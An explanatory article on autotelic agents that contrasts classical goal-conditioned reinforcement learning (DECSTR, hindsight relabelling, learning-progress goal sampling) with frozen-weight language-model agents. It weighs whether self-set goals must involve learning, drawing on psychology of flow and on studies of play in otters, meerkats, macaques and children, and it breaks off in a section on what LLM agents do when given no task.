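# Frozen-weight language-model agents and the link between self-set goals and learning

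## What is an autotelic agent, and what is frozen in a language-model agent?

An autotelic agent, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal), is a program or robot that sets its own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for machines that learn to generate, pursue and master goals without an outside task or reward. The idea grew out of developmental robotics, which models machine learning on the way children learn. Children at free play stumble on something they can do and later try to do it again, without a tutor to set the task. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) treat autotelic programs as the artificial counterpart of such play.

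Agents built on large language models now do something that looks similar. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave a coding assistant a simulated body on an island, told it to be curious and assigned it no task. In thirteen runs of thirty hours each, the agents climbed hills, stacked blocks into towers and set up games such as bowling. The underlying network did not change during the runs. Practising a goal changes an autotelic agent of the older kind, but a language model finishes a project with the same network it started with. If someone then clears the text it is working from, the model usually retains nothing of the project. Researchers disagree on whether an agent must learn from its goals to count as autotelic, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which parts of the older design learn.

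### Goals, policies and skills

The older design comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The usual formal setting has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution ρ₀ of starting states, and a reward function R. An engineer writes R, and the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, to collect as much reward as it can. Colas and colleagues remove R. The remaining four parts describe what the agent can do and how its world responds, but they don't specify a goal, so the agent has to set its own.

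They define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of the outcome and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. The description can be a list of numbers, an image or a sentence. An agent needs both parts, so the words "build a tower" would not be a goal in this sense without a way to tell whether a tower now stands.

DECSTR, an agent from *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020), is a concrete example of the pair z_g and R_g. It controls a simulated robot arm that moves three blocks, and it describes any scene with nine yes-or-no facts: whether each of the three pairs of blocks is close together, and whether each block is above each other block (six ordered pairs). So z_g is a string of nine zeros and ones, and R_g gives a reward when the current scene's string matches z_g. The arm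 can physically produce scenes matching 35 of the 512 possible strings, including pyramids and stacks of two or three blocks.

Other agents base R_g on distance and count the goal as reached when the block is within some tolerance of a target point. Others express the goal in language. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, favour sentences because they can leave out irrelevant details. For example, an agent whose goal is to reach the garden succeeds when it gets there, whatever colour the sky is.

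A goal-conditioned policy is a function Π: S × Z → A that chooses an action based on the current state and a goal, where Z is the space of goal descriptions. With the same blocks on the same table, it can therefore choose different movements for different goals. A skill is a goal together with a policy that can reach it, and a repertoire of skills is a space of goals with a policy trained to reach them. An agent can have a goal but lack the skill, which it acquires through practice. For example, it may be able to represent and recognise a three-block stack but still knock the tower over nine times in ten.

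### The loop, step by step

Colas and colleagues wrote the general procedure down as a short program. It starts with an empty memory, an untrained policy, a reward function, a space of goals and a goal sampler (the rule for picking which goal to try next). Then it repeats these steps:

1. Observe. The agent reads the starting state.
2. Sample a goal. The goal sampler draws a z_g.
3. Act. The policy, given that z_g, runs until the episode ends.
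4. Store. Each transition, meaning a state, the action taken and the state that followed, goes into memory. Experience changes the agent's records here.
5. Relabel. The agent draws a batch of old transitions from memory and attaches goals to them, often different goals from the ones it was pursuing at the time.
6. Score. The agent's own reward function computes a reward for each transition under its new label.
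7. Update the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy on the scored batch. Experience changes what the agent can do here.
8. Update the goals. The agent revises its goal descriptions, its reward function and its goal sampler. Experience changes what the agent will attempt here.

Observing, choosing and acting don't change the agent. Storing adds to its memory, but the policy's only inputs are the current state and goal, so stored transitions don't affect the arm's movements until the policy update runs. Simpler agents also skip part of the last step. DECSTR's nine facts and matching rule are fixed in advance, so experience changes only its policy, its list of configurations known to be reachable, and the probability of picking each one.

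Without relabelling, most self-set goals would teach an agent very little, because a beginner almost always fails and an attempt that earns no reward gives no hint of what to do better. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the remedy with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the shot would have succeeded if the net had been further to the right, so it also shows how to hit a puck to that spot. Relabelling therefore replaces the failed episode's intended goal with a state that the episode did reach, and recomputes the rewards. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

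The simplest test was a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent never receives any reward except −1. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. The next tests used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a distant spot, or pick a box up and hold it in the air, with a reward that registered only success or failure. The algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached a little later in the same episode.

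The experimenters set the goals in these tests, so relabelling by itself does not make an agent autotelic. It turns failed attempts into training data, which do not help the agent until a policy update uses them.

The goal sampler has a different problem. Some goals are trivial and some are impossible, and a few succeed now and then by luck however long the agent practises. A sensible sampler looks for goals on which practice is currently paying off. Akakzia and colleagues had DECSTR test itself regularly and keep its last 1,800 results for each group of goals. Competence C is the success rate over the newer half of those results. Learning progress LP is that rate minus the rate over the older half. The chance of picking group i is then

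P_i = (1 − C_i) × |LP_i| ÷ Σ_j (1 − C_j) × |LP_j|

The formula favours goals whose success rate is changing and still low. It uses the absolute value of LP so that the agent also practises goals whose success rate is falling, and so returns to skills it is forgetting.

### Three blocks, with invented numbers

Suppose an agent of this kind has two goals left to work on, "stack three blocks" and "stack four blocks". The figures in this example are made up, but the formula is real. At first the agent stacks three blocks in 10% of its attempts. Many failed attempts leave two blocks standing. The relabelling step turns those into successes at "stack two blocks", and the policy update makes the movements that produced them more likely. The success rate at three blocks rises to 30% and eventually levels off at 70%. The table shows the sampler at two moments.

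| Moment and goal | Older success rate | Newer success rate | (1 − C) × size of LP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, stack three | 10% | 30% | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.140 | 88% |
| Early, stack four | 0% | 2% | 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.020 | 12% |
| Later, stack three | 68% | 70% | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 6% |
| Later, stack four | 2% | 12% | 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.088 | 94% |

The agent switches to the harder goal without outside instruction. Its progress on three blocks has flattened and its progress on four has begun, partly because lifting and placing carry over, so the sampler picks the four-block goal more often. If the three-block success rate then fell from 70% to 50% while the agent practiced taller towers, the weight for the three-block goal would rise to 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the sampler would choose that goal for more than half of the agent's practice.

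If the blocks are put back on the table and the agent is restarted the next morning, it still succeeds at stacking three blocks seven times in ten and still mostly chooses to try four. The improvement is stored in the policy and in the sampler's tallies, neither of which depends on what the agent currently observes.

The real DECSTR also began with the easy configurations, moved to harder groups as it mastered the earlier ones, and could eventually produce all 35. Akakzia and colleagues report a 95% success rate after about 1.24 million episodes, and a version that picked its goals uniformly at random did significantly worse. After an initial period in which the agent worked alone, a simulated partner helped by setting up the scene with a two-block stack 21% of the time and a three-block stack 9% of the time. As further help, half of all episodes began with a block already in the gripper.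 A later study with five blocks, *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), included agents that used learning progress to choose between goals with no stack and goals with stacks of two to five blocks.

Learning to stack three blocks took more than a million episodes of practice, but a language model may build the same stack within minutes of first encountering the blocks. This difference is one reason the comparison between the two kinds of agent is easily confused.

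### What stays fixed in a deployed language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts large amounts of text well. The developer then usually trains it further to follow instructions and use tools. When people use the model after training, its weights normally stay fixed. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) write the model in use as p_θ(x_t | x_<t), the probability of the next token given all the text so far, where θ stands for the weights. As an agent explores, the text grows and the developer may change how tokens are drawn from the distribution, but θ stays the same even after the agent sees how the world responds.

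They use this observation to argue that such agents explore "stochastically" and should not be called curious. This is a claim about the word "curious", so one can reject it and still accept their description of how the agents work. They also treat the model as one component of a larger system, which may keep its own lasting state outside the weights.

Anything the model knows must be either in its weights or in its context, the text it receives when it answers. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the facts and abilities that training left in the weights parametric memory. The context window is the limit on how much text the context can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and says that it holds one million tokens in the company's current leading models, about three copies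 of *Moby-Dick*. Every message, tool result and reply takes up room in the window, and the model receives the whole accumulated text again at every turn. Accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. When it is nearly full, the software can ask the model to summarize the text and continue from the summary, which may lose details.

The model by itself only produces text. To move a robot arm or run a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the machines that carry them out. The model and harness together make up the agent, and Cloos and colleagues likewise use "agent" for the complete deployed system. A frozen-weight agent is one whose language model keeps the same weights while in use, even if files in the harness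 change every minute.

A reset clears the context between sessions. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that for long-running agents, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A reset may be forced by the size of the context window or chosen by the designers. Anthropic engineers added resets to their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the context limit. The later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed. On the island used by Cloos and colleagues, the software cleared the session every hour and returned the blocks to their starting positions, but the agent kept its own files and could read them in the next hour.

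### The same project on a frozen model

In the bare case, the agent has none of those files. A frozen language model controls an arm through its harness, with three blocks on the table and an opening prompt that assigns no task. The numbers are again invented, to match the earlier example. The model writes that it will try to stack the three blocks, and it succeeds once in its first ten attempts. The tool results show that the top block keeps landing off-centre, and the model writes that it should check the coordinates before letting go. It succeeds seven times in its last ten attempts. It then writes that it will try four blocks next, but the harness clears the context.

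When the new session opens, the agent's success rate is back at one in ten. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), a policy that depends on the weights θ and the context c, and note that experience can affect later behaviour only by changing one or the other. Here θ never changed, and the reset returned c to the opening prompt. The agent therefore has the same probabilities for every action, including its choice of project, as it had at the start of the first session. It may well decide to stack three blocks again, with nothing to indicate that it has already spent an afternoon on them.

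| Step of the loop | Classical agent | Frozen model during the session | Frozen model after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, choose a goal, act | Present | Present | Present, starting from the opening prompt |
| Store what happened | In memory | In the context | Gone |
| Relabel failures and score attempts | Computed on stored transitions | Only as remarks the model writes | Gone |
| Update the policy | The weights change | Missing | Missing |
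| Update goal descriptions and reward function | In the fuller designs | Missing | Missing |
| Update the goal sampler | Tallies shift the odds | Missing, though the text so far can sway the next choice | Odds back where they began |

The frozen model still carries out the first half of the loop, which is the part an observer sees. Its weights don't update, and the reset also erases its store. Whether the rise from one in ten to seven in ten was learning while it lasted is disputed, but none of it carried over to the second session.

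The invented figures don't account for skills the model already had. A capable model might stack three blocks seven times in ten from the very first attempt, because its training covered a great deal of text about objects, coordinates and robot commands. If it set that goal and reached it, it would be using a skill in the formal sense, a goal with a policy that can reach it, but the skill would not have come from the project. Amayuelas and colleagues warn against confusing what an agent already knew with what it learned by interacting with its environment. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the agent after its free activity with an identical agent that had none.

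The contrast depends on whether anything the agent does changes something that its later behaviour depends on, not on the type of network. Anyone could freeze DECSTR by deleting the update steps after training. It would still pick configurations and build them, but it would never get better at any of them. A language model can also keep training while it works.

An experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues suggests how much a trace can help. They ran a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing faults in a single code repository or in queries to a single database. With no trace kept between tasks, the model solved an average of 28.8%. With the same frozen weights, it solved 49.4% when the harness replayed earlier attempts in the context, using the best of the replay rules they tried. Adding weight updates to that rule raised the average to 51.6%. The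 researchers supplied the tasks and existing test programs graded them, so these gains are for assigned work. Self-set projects might leave less useful traces.

For the three-block project, a trace could stay in any of four places:

- The context can hold the full record of the attempts, which the model can use at once and which lasts until the window fills or a reset clears it.
- Notes are text files in which the agent writes down what it found, such as the need to check coordinates before letting go, and which the harness or the agent brings back into the context of a later session.
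- A skill library stores the procedure itself as a reusable program or a written recipe, much as some of the island agents of Cloos and colleagues wrote scripts that arranged blocks into patterns.
- The weights can absorb the experience through further training, which takes up no room in the context but, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, costs more and can make the model worse at other tasks.

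## Does "autotelic" require learning?

After the reset, the frozen model in the block-stacking example chooses a project and works on it just as it did the first time. Definitions of "autotelic" differ on whether such an agent qualifies, and the survey that brought the word into machine learning contains support for both answers.

### Choosing goals and mastering them

When Colas and colleagues introduce the term, they apply it to agents with an intrinsic motivation to "represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". "Master" could mean having command of a skill or gaining it, but they mean gaining it, because they define the research problem as getting agents to learn to do these four things, starting with no goals and ending with a repertoire of skills. A frozen model that decides to stack blocks and never gets better at it is therefore not autotelic in this mastery sense. *Autotelic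 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later overview of the field, lists fewer requirements but still includes mastery.

Later, Colas and colleagues call autotelic "any architecture where the agent selects its own goals". This selection sense is much easier to satisfy. They list four things an agent might learn about goals: how to describe them, which ones exist, which to attempt next and how to score an attempt. The agent only has to choose which goal to attempt. An engineer can supply the rest, as with DECSTR's nine facts, and the result is still a "simple" autotelic agent.

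Colas and colleagues apply this sense of "autotelic" broadly. At the start of each episode, Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a number that sets the balance between rewards from the game and rewards it generates for itself. Its developers described this as a way of shaping rewards and didn't mention goals. Colas and colleagues treat the number as a goal, count the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, and conclude that, on this view, Agent57 is autotelic. If picking a mixing weight is enough, a language model that writes "I will try to build an arch" and starts collecting blocks seems to qualify easily.

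Their glossary has a third wording, in which autotelic agents "generate their own goals and learning signals". In DECSTR, the learning signal is the reward, which a matching rule computes and the policy update uses. A frozen model produces something comparable when it writes that the tower fell because the top block landed off-centre. That remark can influence the next attempt, but no algorithm uses it to update the model's weights. Under this wording, whether a frozen model is autotelic depends on whether a signal with no effect beyond the current session counts as a learning signal.

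Colas and colleagues probably didn't mean to offer competing definitions. The selection clause appears in a description of reinforcement-learning agents, all of which update their policies, so any agent there that selected its own goals also learned from them. The survey's abstract also calls autotelic agents "learning agents." The selection clause therefore seems to take learning for granted. But because the word was used there only for agents that learned, this reading doesn't settle whether to extend it to language models, which can invent and finish projects without practice.

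### The activity as its own reward

Psychologists used "autotelic" long before machine-learning researchers did. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and other people who became deeply absorbed in difficult activities, often with no money or status to gain. He called these activities autotelic. In *The Architecture of Flow*, the AI researcher Luc Steels explains this own-sake sense of the word: the drive comes from the person, not from rewards and punishments given by others.

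The Greek roots of "autotelic" allow both readings. In machine learning, the "self" is the agent, which sets its own goals. In the own-sake sense, the "self" can be the activity, which is its own goal. A person can be autotelic in one sense but not the other. A freelance journalist who chooses her own subjects but writes only for the fee fits only the first sense. A chess player whose coach assigns him an opponent and an opening may still play for the sake of the game.

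In his 1977 essay "Words on Play", the philosopher Bernard Suits used the own-sake sense of "autotelic" to define play. He held that people play when they temporarily divert resources from practical purposes to autotelic activities. A child who sculpts her mashed potato is playing, because the potato was for eating. She counts as playing whether or not she gets better at sculpting.

Learning plays a larger part in Csikszentmihalyi's account of why people persist in autotelic activities. He observed that these activities often produce a state he called flow, in which people concentrate on a narrow field, lose their sense of time, feel competent and stop worrying about whether the activity will be productive. Steels describes flow as a frequent side effect of autotelic activity, so an activity can be autotelic without it. Flow tends to occur when a person has the skill to cope with a demanding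 challenge. People become anxious when the challenge is too great for their skill and bored when it is too small.

The balance between challenge and skill never lasts. A climber who repeats a route gets better at it, becomes bored, and looks for a harder one. Steels concludes that someone who seeks flow keeps moving to new challenges. Because rising skill drives this search, a frozen agent whose skill never changed would have no such reason to leave a task that suited it.

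In *The Autotelic Principle* (2004), Steels turned this psychology into a rule for building machines. An agent that follows the rule monitors its skill through its performance, estimates how challenging its situation is, and keeps the two in balance. Steels (2003) had already tested the rule on simulated agents that were developing a language. Experimenters usually stage this development themselves, so that the agents acquire words first, then simple constructions, then more complex ones. With the autotelic principle, the agents regulated the growth in complexity on their own.

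*The Architecture of Flow* describes an agent that compares its present skill and challenge with its own past averages. The best experience comes when both are above average, whereas low challenge with low skill produces apathy, even though the two are in balance. The agent can raise the challenge by looking for harder situations or by handling the same situation more thoroughly. For example, a vision system can identify every object in a scene instead of making out only vague contours. The agent weighs the quality of the experience alongside usefulness when choosing an action, so it sometimes prefers a less useful one. Steels found in experiments that such agents also need to disrupt their challenge levels occasionally, or they settle into a comfortable state and miss the chance to reach a higher one.

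Comparing an agent's present skill with its past average makes the measure depend on learning. If an agent repeats one task at a constant 70% success rate, its average is also 70%, so its present skill never exceeds its average. Its success rate can rise and fall as it switches between tasks, but it can stay above its average at a single task only if its skill has grown. This suited Steels, who wanted machines that develop. His patent application *Regulating the growth of complexity in developmental systems* (2005) describes an autotelic mechanism for driving a system's development. Csikszentmihalyi's climbers climbed for the sake of climbing and improved as a result, whereas Steels gave his agents a substitute for that motive so that they would improve.

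### Motive, function and result

The dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish motive, function and result. A motive is whatever moves an agent to act at the time. A disposition's function is the purpose a designer had in building it, or the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. A result is what the activity brings about. For example, the motive of someone who drinks diet lemonade is to taste something sweet. The function of the human liking for sweetness is presumably to get people to take in energy. The result is that the drinker takes in almost no energy, though they enjoy the drink all the same.

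The best argument for requiring learning appeals to the purpose of setting goals. Colas and colleagues gave agents the ability to set goals so that the agents would acquire skills, and each part of the loop described earlier contributes to that. If an engineer deletes the policy update, the agent can still choose goals and score attempts, but doing so no longer helps it acquire skills. On this view, "autotelic" shouldn't cover such an agent, because researchers introduced the word for a way of acquiring skills. Amayuelas and colleagues are similarly strict about the word "curious", for which they set out five requirements.

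The selection sense is also too broad. A music player on shuffle picks the next track, plays it and registers when it has finished. It represents an outcome and tests whether that outcome has occurred, so it meets the formal definition of a goal, and it chooses the goal itself. Yet hardly anyone would call it autotelic. Requiring learning would exclude the music player, but so would requiring a motive or the ability to invent goals that weren't already on a list.

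A defender of the frozen agent can reply that a thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, as a blind eye is still an eye. By this reasoning, DECSTR with its update steps deleted would still be an autotelic agent, though a disabled one. This reply works well for DECSTR but doesn't help a language model much. Unless the model's developers trained it to propose projects so that it would improve by practising them, its goal-setting never had the function of helping it learn. Judged by function, the disabled DECSTR therefore has a better claim to be called autotelic than a frozen language model with far more inventive projects.

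One argument against requiring learning is that "autotelic" describes a motive. A woman who plays chess every week because she enjoys it plays for its own sake. If she later discovers that her rating hasn't moved in ten years, she may be disappointed, but she has no reason to revise her account of why she played. Her rating depends on her sleep, her health and the strength of her opponents, which are not part of her motive.

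Suppose two copies of a language model spend an afternoon on the same project and produce identical text. That evening, an engineer clears one session and uses the record of the other to train the model further. If an activity had to involve learning to be autotelic, only the work used for training would have been autotelic. It would be strange for that to depend on something that happened after both copies had finished.

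The argument works for activities, but machine-learning researchers mostly apply "autotelic" to agents. Whether an agent has a mechanism for learning from its goals when it acts doesn't depend on what an engineer does later. So someone can consistently hold that an activity needs only a motive to be autotelic, while an agent of the kind Colas and colleagues had in mind also needs a working way to learn. Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify whether they are describing activities or agents. The remaining question is whether learning is the most important feature of such agents.

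An agent can be built for learning and still pursue only its current goal. Colas and colleagues separate function from motive in this way to some degree. They suggest testing autotelic agents on tasks that an experimenter sets after a period of free exploration, but they warn that the scores are a proxy and should not be treated as the explicit objective of the exploration. They compare the agents to people, whose ways of discovering skills evolved through natural selection without being aimed at any particular later task.

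### A master and an amnesiac

If "autotelic" requires learning, the requirement must concern an agent's history or capacities rather than continuous improvement. Suppose a retired concert pianist freely chooses to play the same few Bach preludes every morning, and plays them beautifully, but hasn't improved in years. Requiring continuous improvement would take the label from her at the height of her ability, which would make little sense for a definition that includes mastery. She has still learned the preludes through practice, and she would work out a new fingering if she injured a finger.

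An agent that followed only learning progress would have no reason to prefer one goal to another once it stopped improving. When all of DECSTR's success rates have levelled off, every weight in its goal-choosing formula is zero, and the formula has to divide zero by zero. The pianist still prefers Bach, so learning progress can't be her whole motive. Flow theory predicts that she will get bored unless she finds some new difficulty, perhaps in the phrasing. If she finds none and still doesn't get bored, she is playing for its own sake without the conditions that usually produce flow.

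A capable language model that stacks three blocks on its first attempt resembles a master pianist in that it performs well and doesn't improve. Unlike the pianist, it didn't gain its ability through its own practice, and because its weights are frozen, it can't develop a new technique that will last after a reset.

A brain infection in 1985 left Clive Wearing, an English conductor and musicologist, with dense amnesia. He lost almost all ability to form new memories of events, but he could still read music, play the piano and conduct. He could absorb himself in a piece and soon afterwards have no memory of playing it, yet his playing still seems to have been an end in itself.

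Real amnesia is an imperfect comparison with frozen weights, because people who can't remember practising may still benefit from it. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Henry Molaison, a patient with severe amnesia, got better over three days at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before. For a closer match, suppose that, because of an illness, a pianist's playing leaves no trace in her brain by the next morning. She chooses a piece she learned before the illness and plays it with evident pleasure. She still seems to be playing for its own sake, so the own-sake sense of "autotelic" does not require lasting learning.

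That conclusion doesn't carry over to the frozen model without further evidence. We credit the pianist with a motive because she is human, shows pleasure, and sought out the piano before she fell ill. The island agents of Cloos and colleagues were instructed to be curious, so they could have been playing games to comply with the prompt. Without the requirement to learn, "autotelic" still requires a motive, which may be harder to establish for language models than learning.

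| Case | Selection sense | Mastery sense | Own-sake sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECSTR in training | Yes | Yes | Unclear whether it has a motive at all |
| DECSTR with its updates deleted | Yes | Only for skills it gained earlier | Unclear, as before |
| Pianist who no longer improves | Yes | Yes, by history and capacity | Yes |
| Pianist who retains nothing new | Yes | Only for pieces she learned earlier | Yes |
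| Frozen language model, context cleared | Yes | No | Unclear: it may be following its prompt |

### Does play have to teach?

The distinction between motive and result would rarely matter in practice if play reliably taught something, and biologists have looked for evidence that it does. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison, Reed and colleagues, 2020) gives the widely accepted definition of play as repeated behaviour that seems to have no function, differs from its practical counterpart and begins when the animal is relaxed. Learning is not part of that definition. One of the oldest theories of play, which Karl Groos put forward in the 1890s, is that young animals play to practise skills they will need as adults.

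Otters lie on their backs and pass stones rapidly between their forepaws, much as they do when handling shellfish. Allison and colleagues studied 50 otters at three sites in the UK: 44 Asian small-clawed otters, which pick the meat out of crabs and shellfish, and six smooth-coated otters, which mainly eat fish. They recorded each otter's behaviour every three minutes over a total of 12 hours, then gave the otters minced meat inside medicine bottles, slit tennis balls and pairs of Duplo bricks. If juggling stones makes otters better at extracting food, those that juggled most should have done best.

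The otters extracted the food in 65 of 105 usable trials, but an otter's rate of juggling predicted neither its success (p = 0.77) nor how long it needed to handle a puzzle before solving it (p = 0.92). The otters juggled more when hungry. The median otter was seen juggling 4.5 times when hungry and once when recently fed. In a University of Exeter statement (2020), Allison drew the same distinction between motive and function, treating hunger as the likely immediate driver of juggling and its ultimate function as a separate, unanswered question.

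Allison and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle could hide a benefit of juggling, because an otter with nimble paws might still fail to understand how a bottle opens. They also think juggling may help the motor development of young otters, which juggled more than adults in their prime. Their data count against the specific claim that more juggling makes an otter better at getting at food.

Play fighting has also been studied in meerkats, where the stakes are higher because the winner of a serious fight for dominance gets to breed. The zoologist Lynda Sharpe followed wild meerkats in the Kalahari. *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) describes how she recorded the play of 45 pups from eight litters and then tracked their lives, mainly to find out whether play strengthens social bonds. Some pups played much more than others. In one litter, a pup called Mimi played twice as often as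 two of the others. Sharpe's doctoral thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (2005), reports that play fighting did not improve later fighting. Animals that won dominance had played no more often, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Comparing littermates strengthens the study because they are the same age and belong to the same group.

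Sharpe couldn't run an experiment because she had no way to stop wild meerkats from playing. On her blog, Mainly Mongoose (2011), she argues that her negative result is more useful than a positive one would have been. If playful pups had won more fights, that would have shown only that play may teach fighting, since something else might explain both. She reasons that finding no link rules the idea out. That conclusion is slightly too strong. If a pup learns all it ever will from play fighting in the first hour, and every pup gets that hour, then heavy players will fight no better than light ones even though play taught them all. Experiments can avoid this problem by removing opportunities to play. Schulz (2025), in *Play*, cites one in which kittens raised without toys became as successful at hunting as kittens raised with them, although kittens can pounce without toys.

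Other studies do find a benefit. For *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth* (2015), Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner observed wild young Assamese macaques at a sanctuary in Thailand, identified as Phu Khieo in Innovations Report's *A childhood dilemma*. They recorded how much the animals ran, leapt and climbed in play and when they acquired new motor skills, and measured their growth from photographs. Monkeys that played more acquired motor skills sooner but grew more slowly, and play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth. According to Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, the young macaques kept playing in seasons when food was scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that play only burns off spare energy. Allison and colleagues also cite work on juvenile Belding's ground squirrels in which more play fighting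 was associated with better motor skills.

The macaque study is observational too, so strong infants might both play more and develop faster. Still, its result need not conflict with Sharpe's, since practice may well improve leaping without affecting which meerkat becomes dominant. The macaques gained the kind of skill they were exercising, soon after exercising it, while Sharpe looked for an effect on serious fights much later in life.

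These studies support separating motive from result, because biologists could identify an activity as play and then find that it taught the expected skill in some species but not in others. They don't give an example of play without any learning, however. An otter that gets no better at opening bottles still has a brain that changes with experience. Sharpe concluded that the most likely function of play is to promote the growth of the cerebral cortex, which would be a lasting change in the animal even if play taught no particular skill. A frozen model that loses its context retains no comparable change.

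### Goals with no obvious use

Human play is even harder to explain as practice. Schulz loosely defines play as willingly taking on seemingly unnecessary burdens to pursue idiosyncratic ends. This is close to Suits's description of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

Children seem to recognise play by its needless effort. In one experiment in *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), 24 children, mostly of preschool age, saw three short stories in which one character did a job efficiently and another did it wastefully. In one story, for example, one character ran straight to a box to fetch a key, while the other hopped there in a spiral. When asked which character was playing, 14 children chose the wasteful one every time and nine more chose it twice out of three. In a second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched pencils and stickers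 themselves. They acted efficiently when an adult asked for help, but went to needless effort when the adult invited them to play a game. Clumsiness doesn't explain the difference, because the same children could do the job efficiently.

Adults set themselves equally odd goals. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. In *In praise of folly*, Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024) argue that such goals are valuable even when they are foolish or impossible, and even when the person isn't seeking information. A goal's structure organises thought. Anyone who wants to use every parking space has to map the spaces, keep a record and plan for the ones that are usually full. Measuring ideas against the goal can lead a person to ideas that go beyond what they already knew or had observed. Schulz also suggests, in what she calls speculation, that some human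 play may be rewarding because it supports thinking, whether or not it supports learning.

This weakens the argument from function, which assumed that agents set goals to acquire skills. If goals also help an agent think, a language model could get some of that benefit within a single session, without a weight update. For example, deciding to build an arch gives the model a reason to work out which block must go in last, and a way to judge its plan.

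But Chu and colleagues' argument also depends on plans outlasting the goals they were made for. They argue that plans people make for odd reasons can spread to others who don't share those reasons, and that later generations adapt them, so arbitrary goals drive cultural evolution. Wild's method for surveying a car park would be useful to someone with no interest in his ambition, provided that he remembered it or wrote it down. A frozen model's plan for an arch can be useful in the same way if it is saved to a file or shared with someone before the context is cleared.

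## What projects do frozen models choose, and do they choose ones they could learn from?

Saving a plan to a file helps an agent later only if the plan contains something the agent couldn't have written anyway. If a frozen model records how to build a tower it could always build, it has a record of the project but has learned nothing from it. A self-set goal can therefore fail to produce learning because the agent keeps nothing from the attempt, or because there was nothing new to learn. Judging the goals that language models choose requires knowing what they do when they have tools but no task.

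### Many models choose nothing

The selection sense of "autotelic" requires only that an agent pick its own goals, but many models don't pick any. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models in folders of records from four invented public services, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward plan. The agents could read and write files, run Python code or declare themselves finished. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task, with wording such as "Do what you want." The agents opened the records in 96.9% of these runs, but only 18.7% of the runs led to a document or a self-chosen task. In 80.3% of the runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the limit of 50 turns or ran out of time. It spent much of that time rereading files.

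The folders contained plenty of work to do, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. Nine of the models mentioned at least one such problem in 72% of their runs without a task, but worked on one in only 4.3%. They knew how to use the tools, since they produced something in 86% of runs when explicitly asked for a short summary file. Part of the inactivity may come from the set-up. The agents could not ask anyone questions, and in 32.4% of the runs without a task they wrote that they needed an instruction. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, so a model that acts mainly in response to events would look passive.

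Behavior varied far more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in about half of them it wrote only boilerplate, such as a file with a stock greeting. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped.

All ten are small or older models, and stronger ones seem to be busier. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models mostly wrote contemplative essays when they were free to write anything, but chose different tasks from one another once they had tools. The more capable models did more and covered more topics in a session, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early. Idleness may become rarer as models improve. But to be "autotelic" even in the selection sense, a language model has to set goals such as "I will build an arch" without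 being asked, not just be able to write them. Whether it does so depends on the model and its harness.

### Ants, self-study and philosophy

A harness can make idling harder. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three times each, for ten cycles per run. Szeider told the agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Its final answer in each cycle became a private note to itself, and the harness immediately started the next cycle. The agent could message a human operator, and it had a key-value memory, where it could save text under a name and look it up later. According to the prompt, the agent also received its full history of messages and thoughts at each cycle, so the ten cycles were more like one long session than ten sessions with resets between them.

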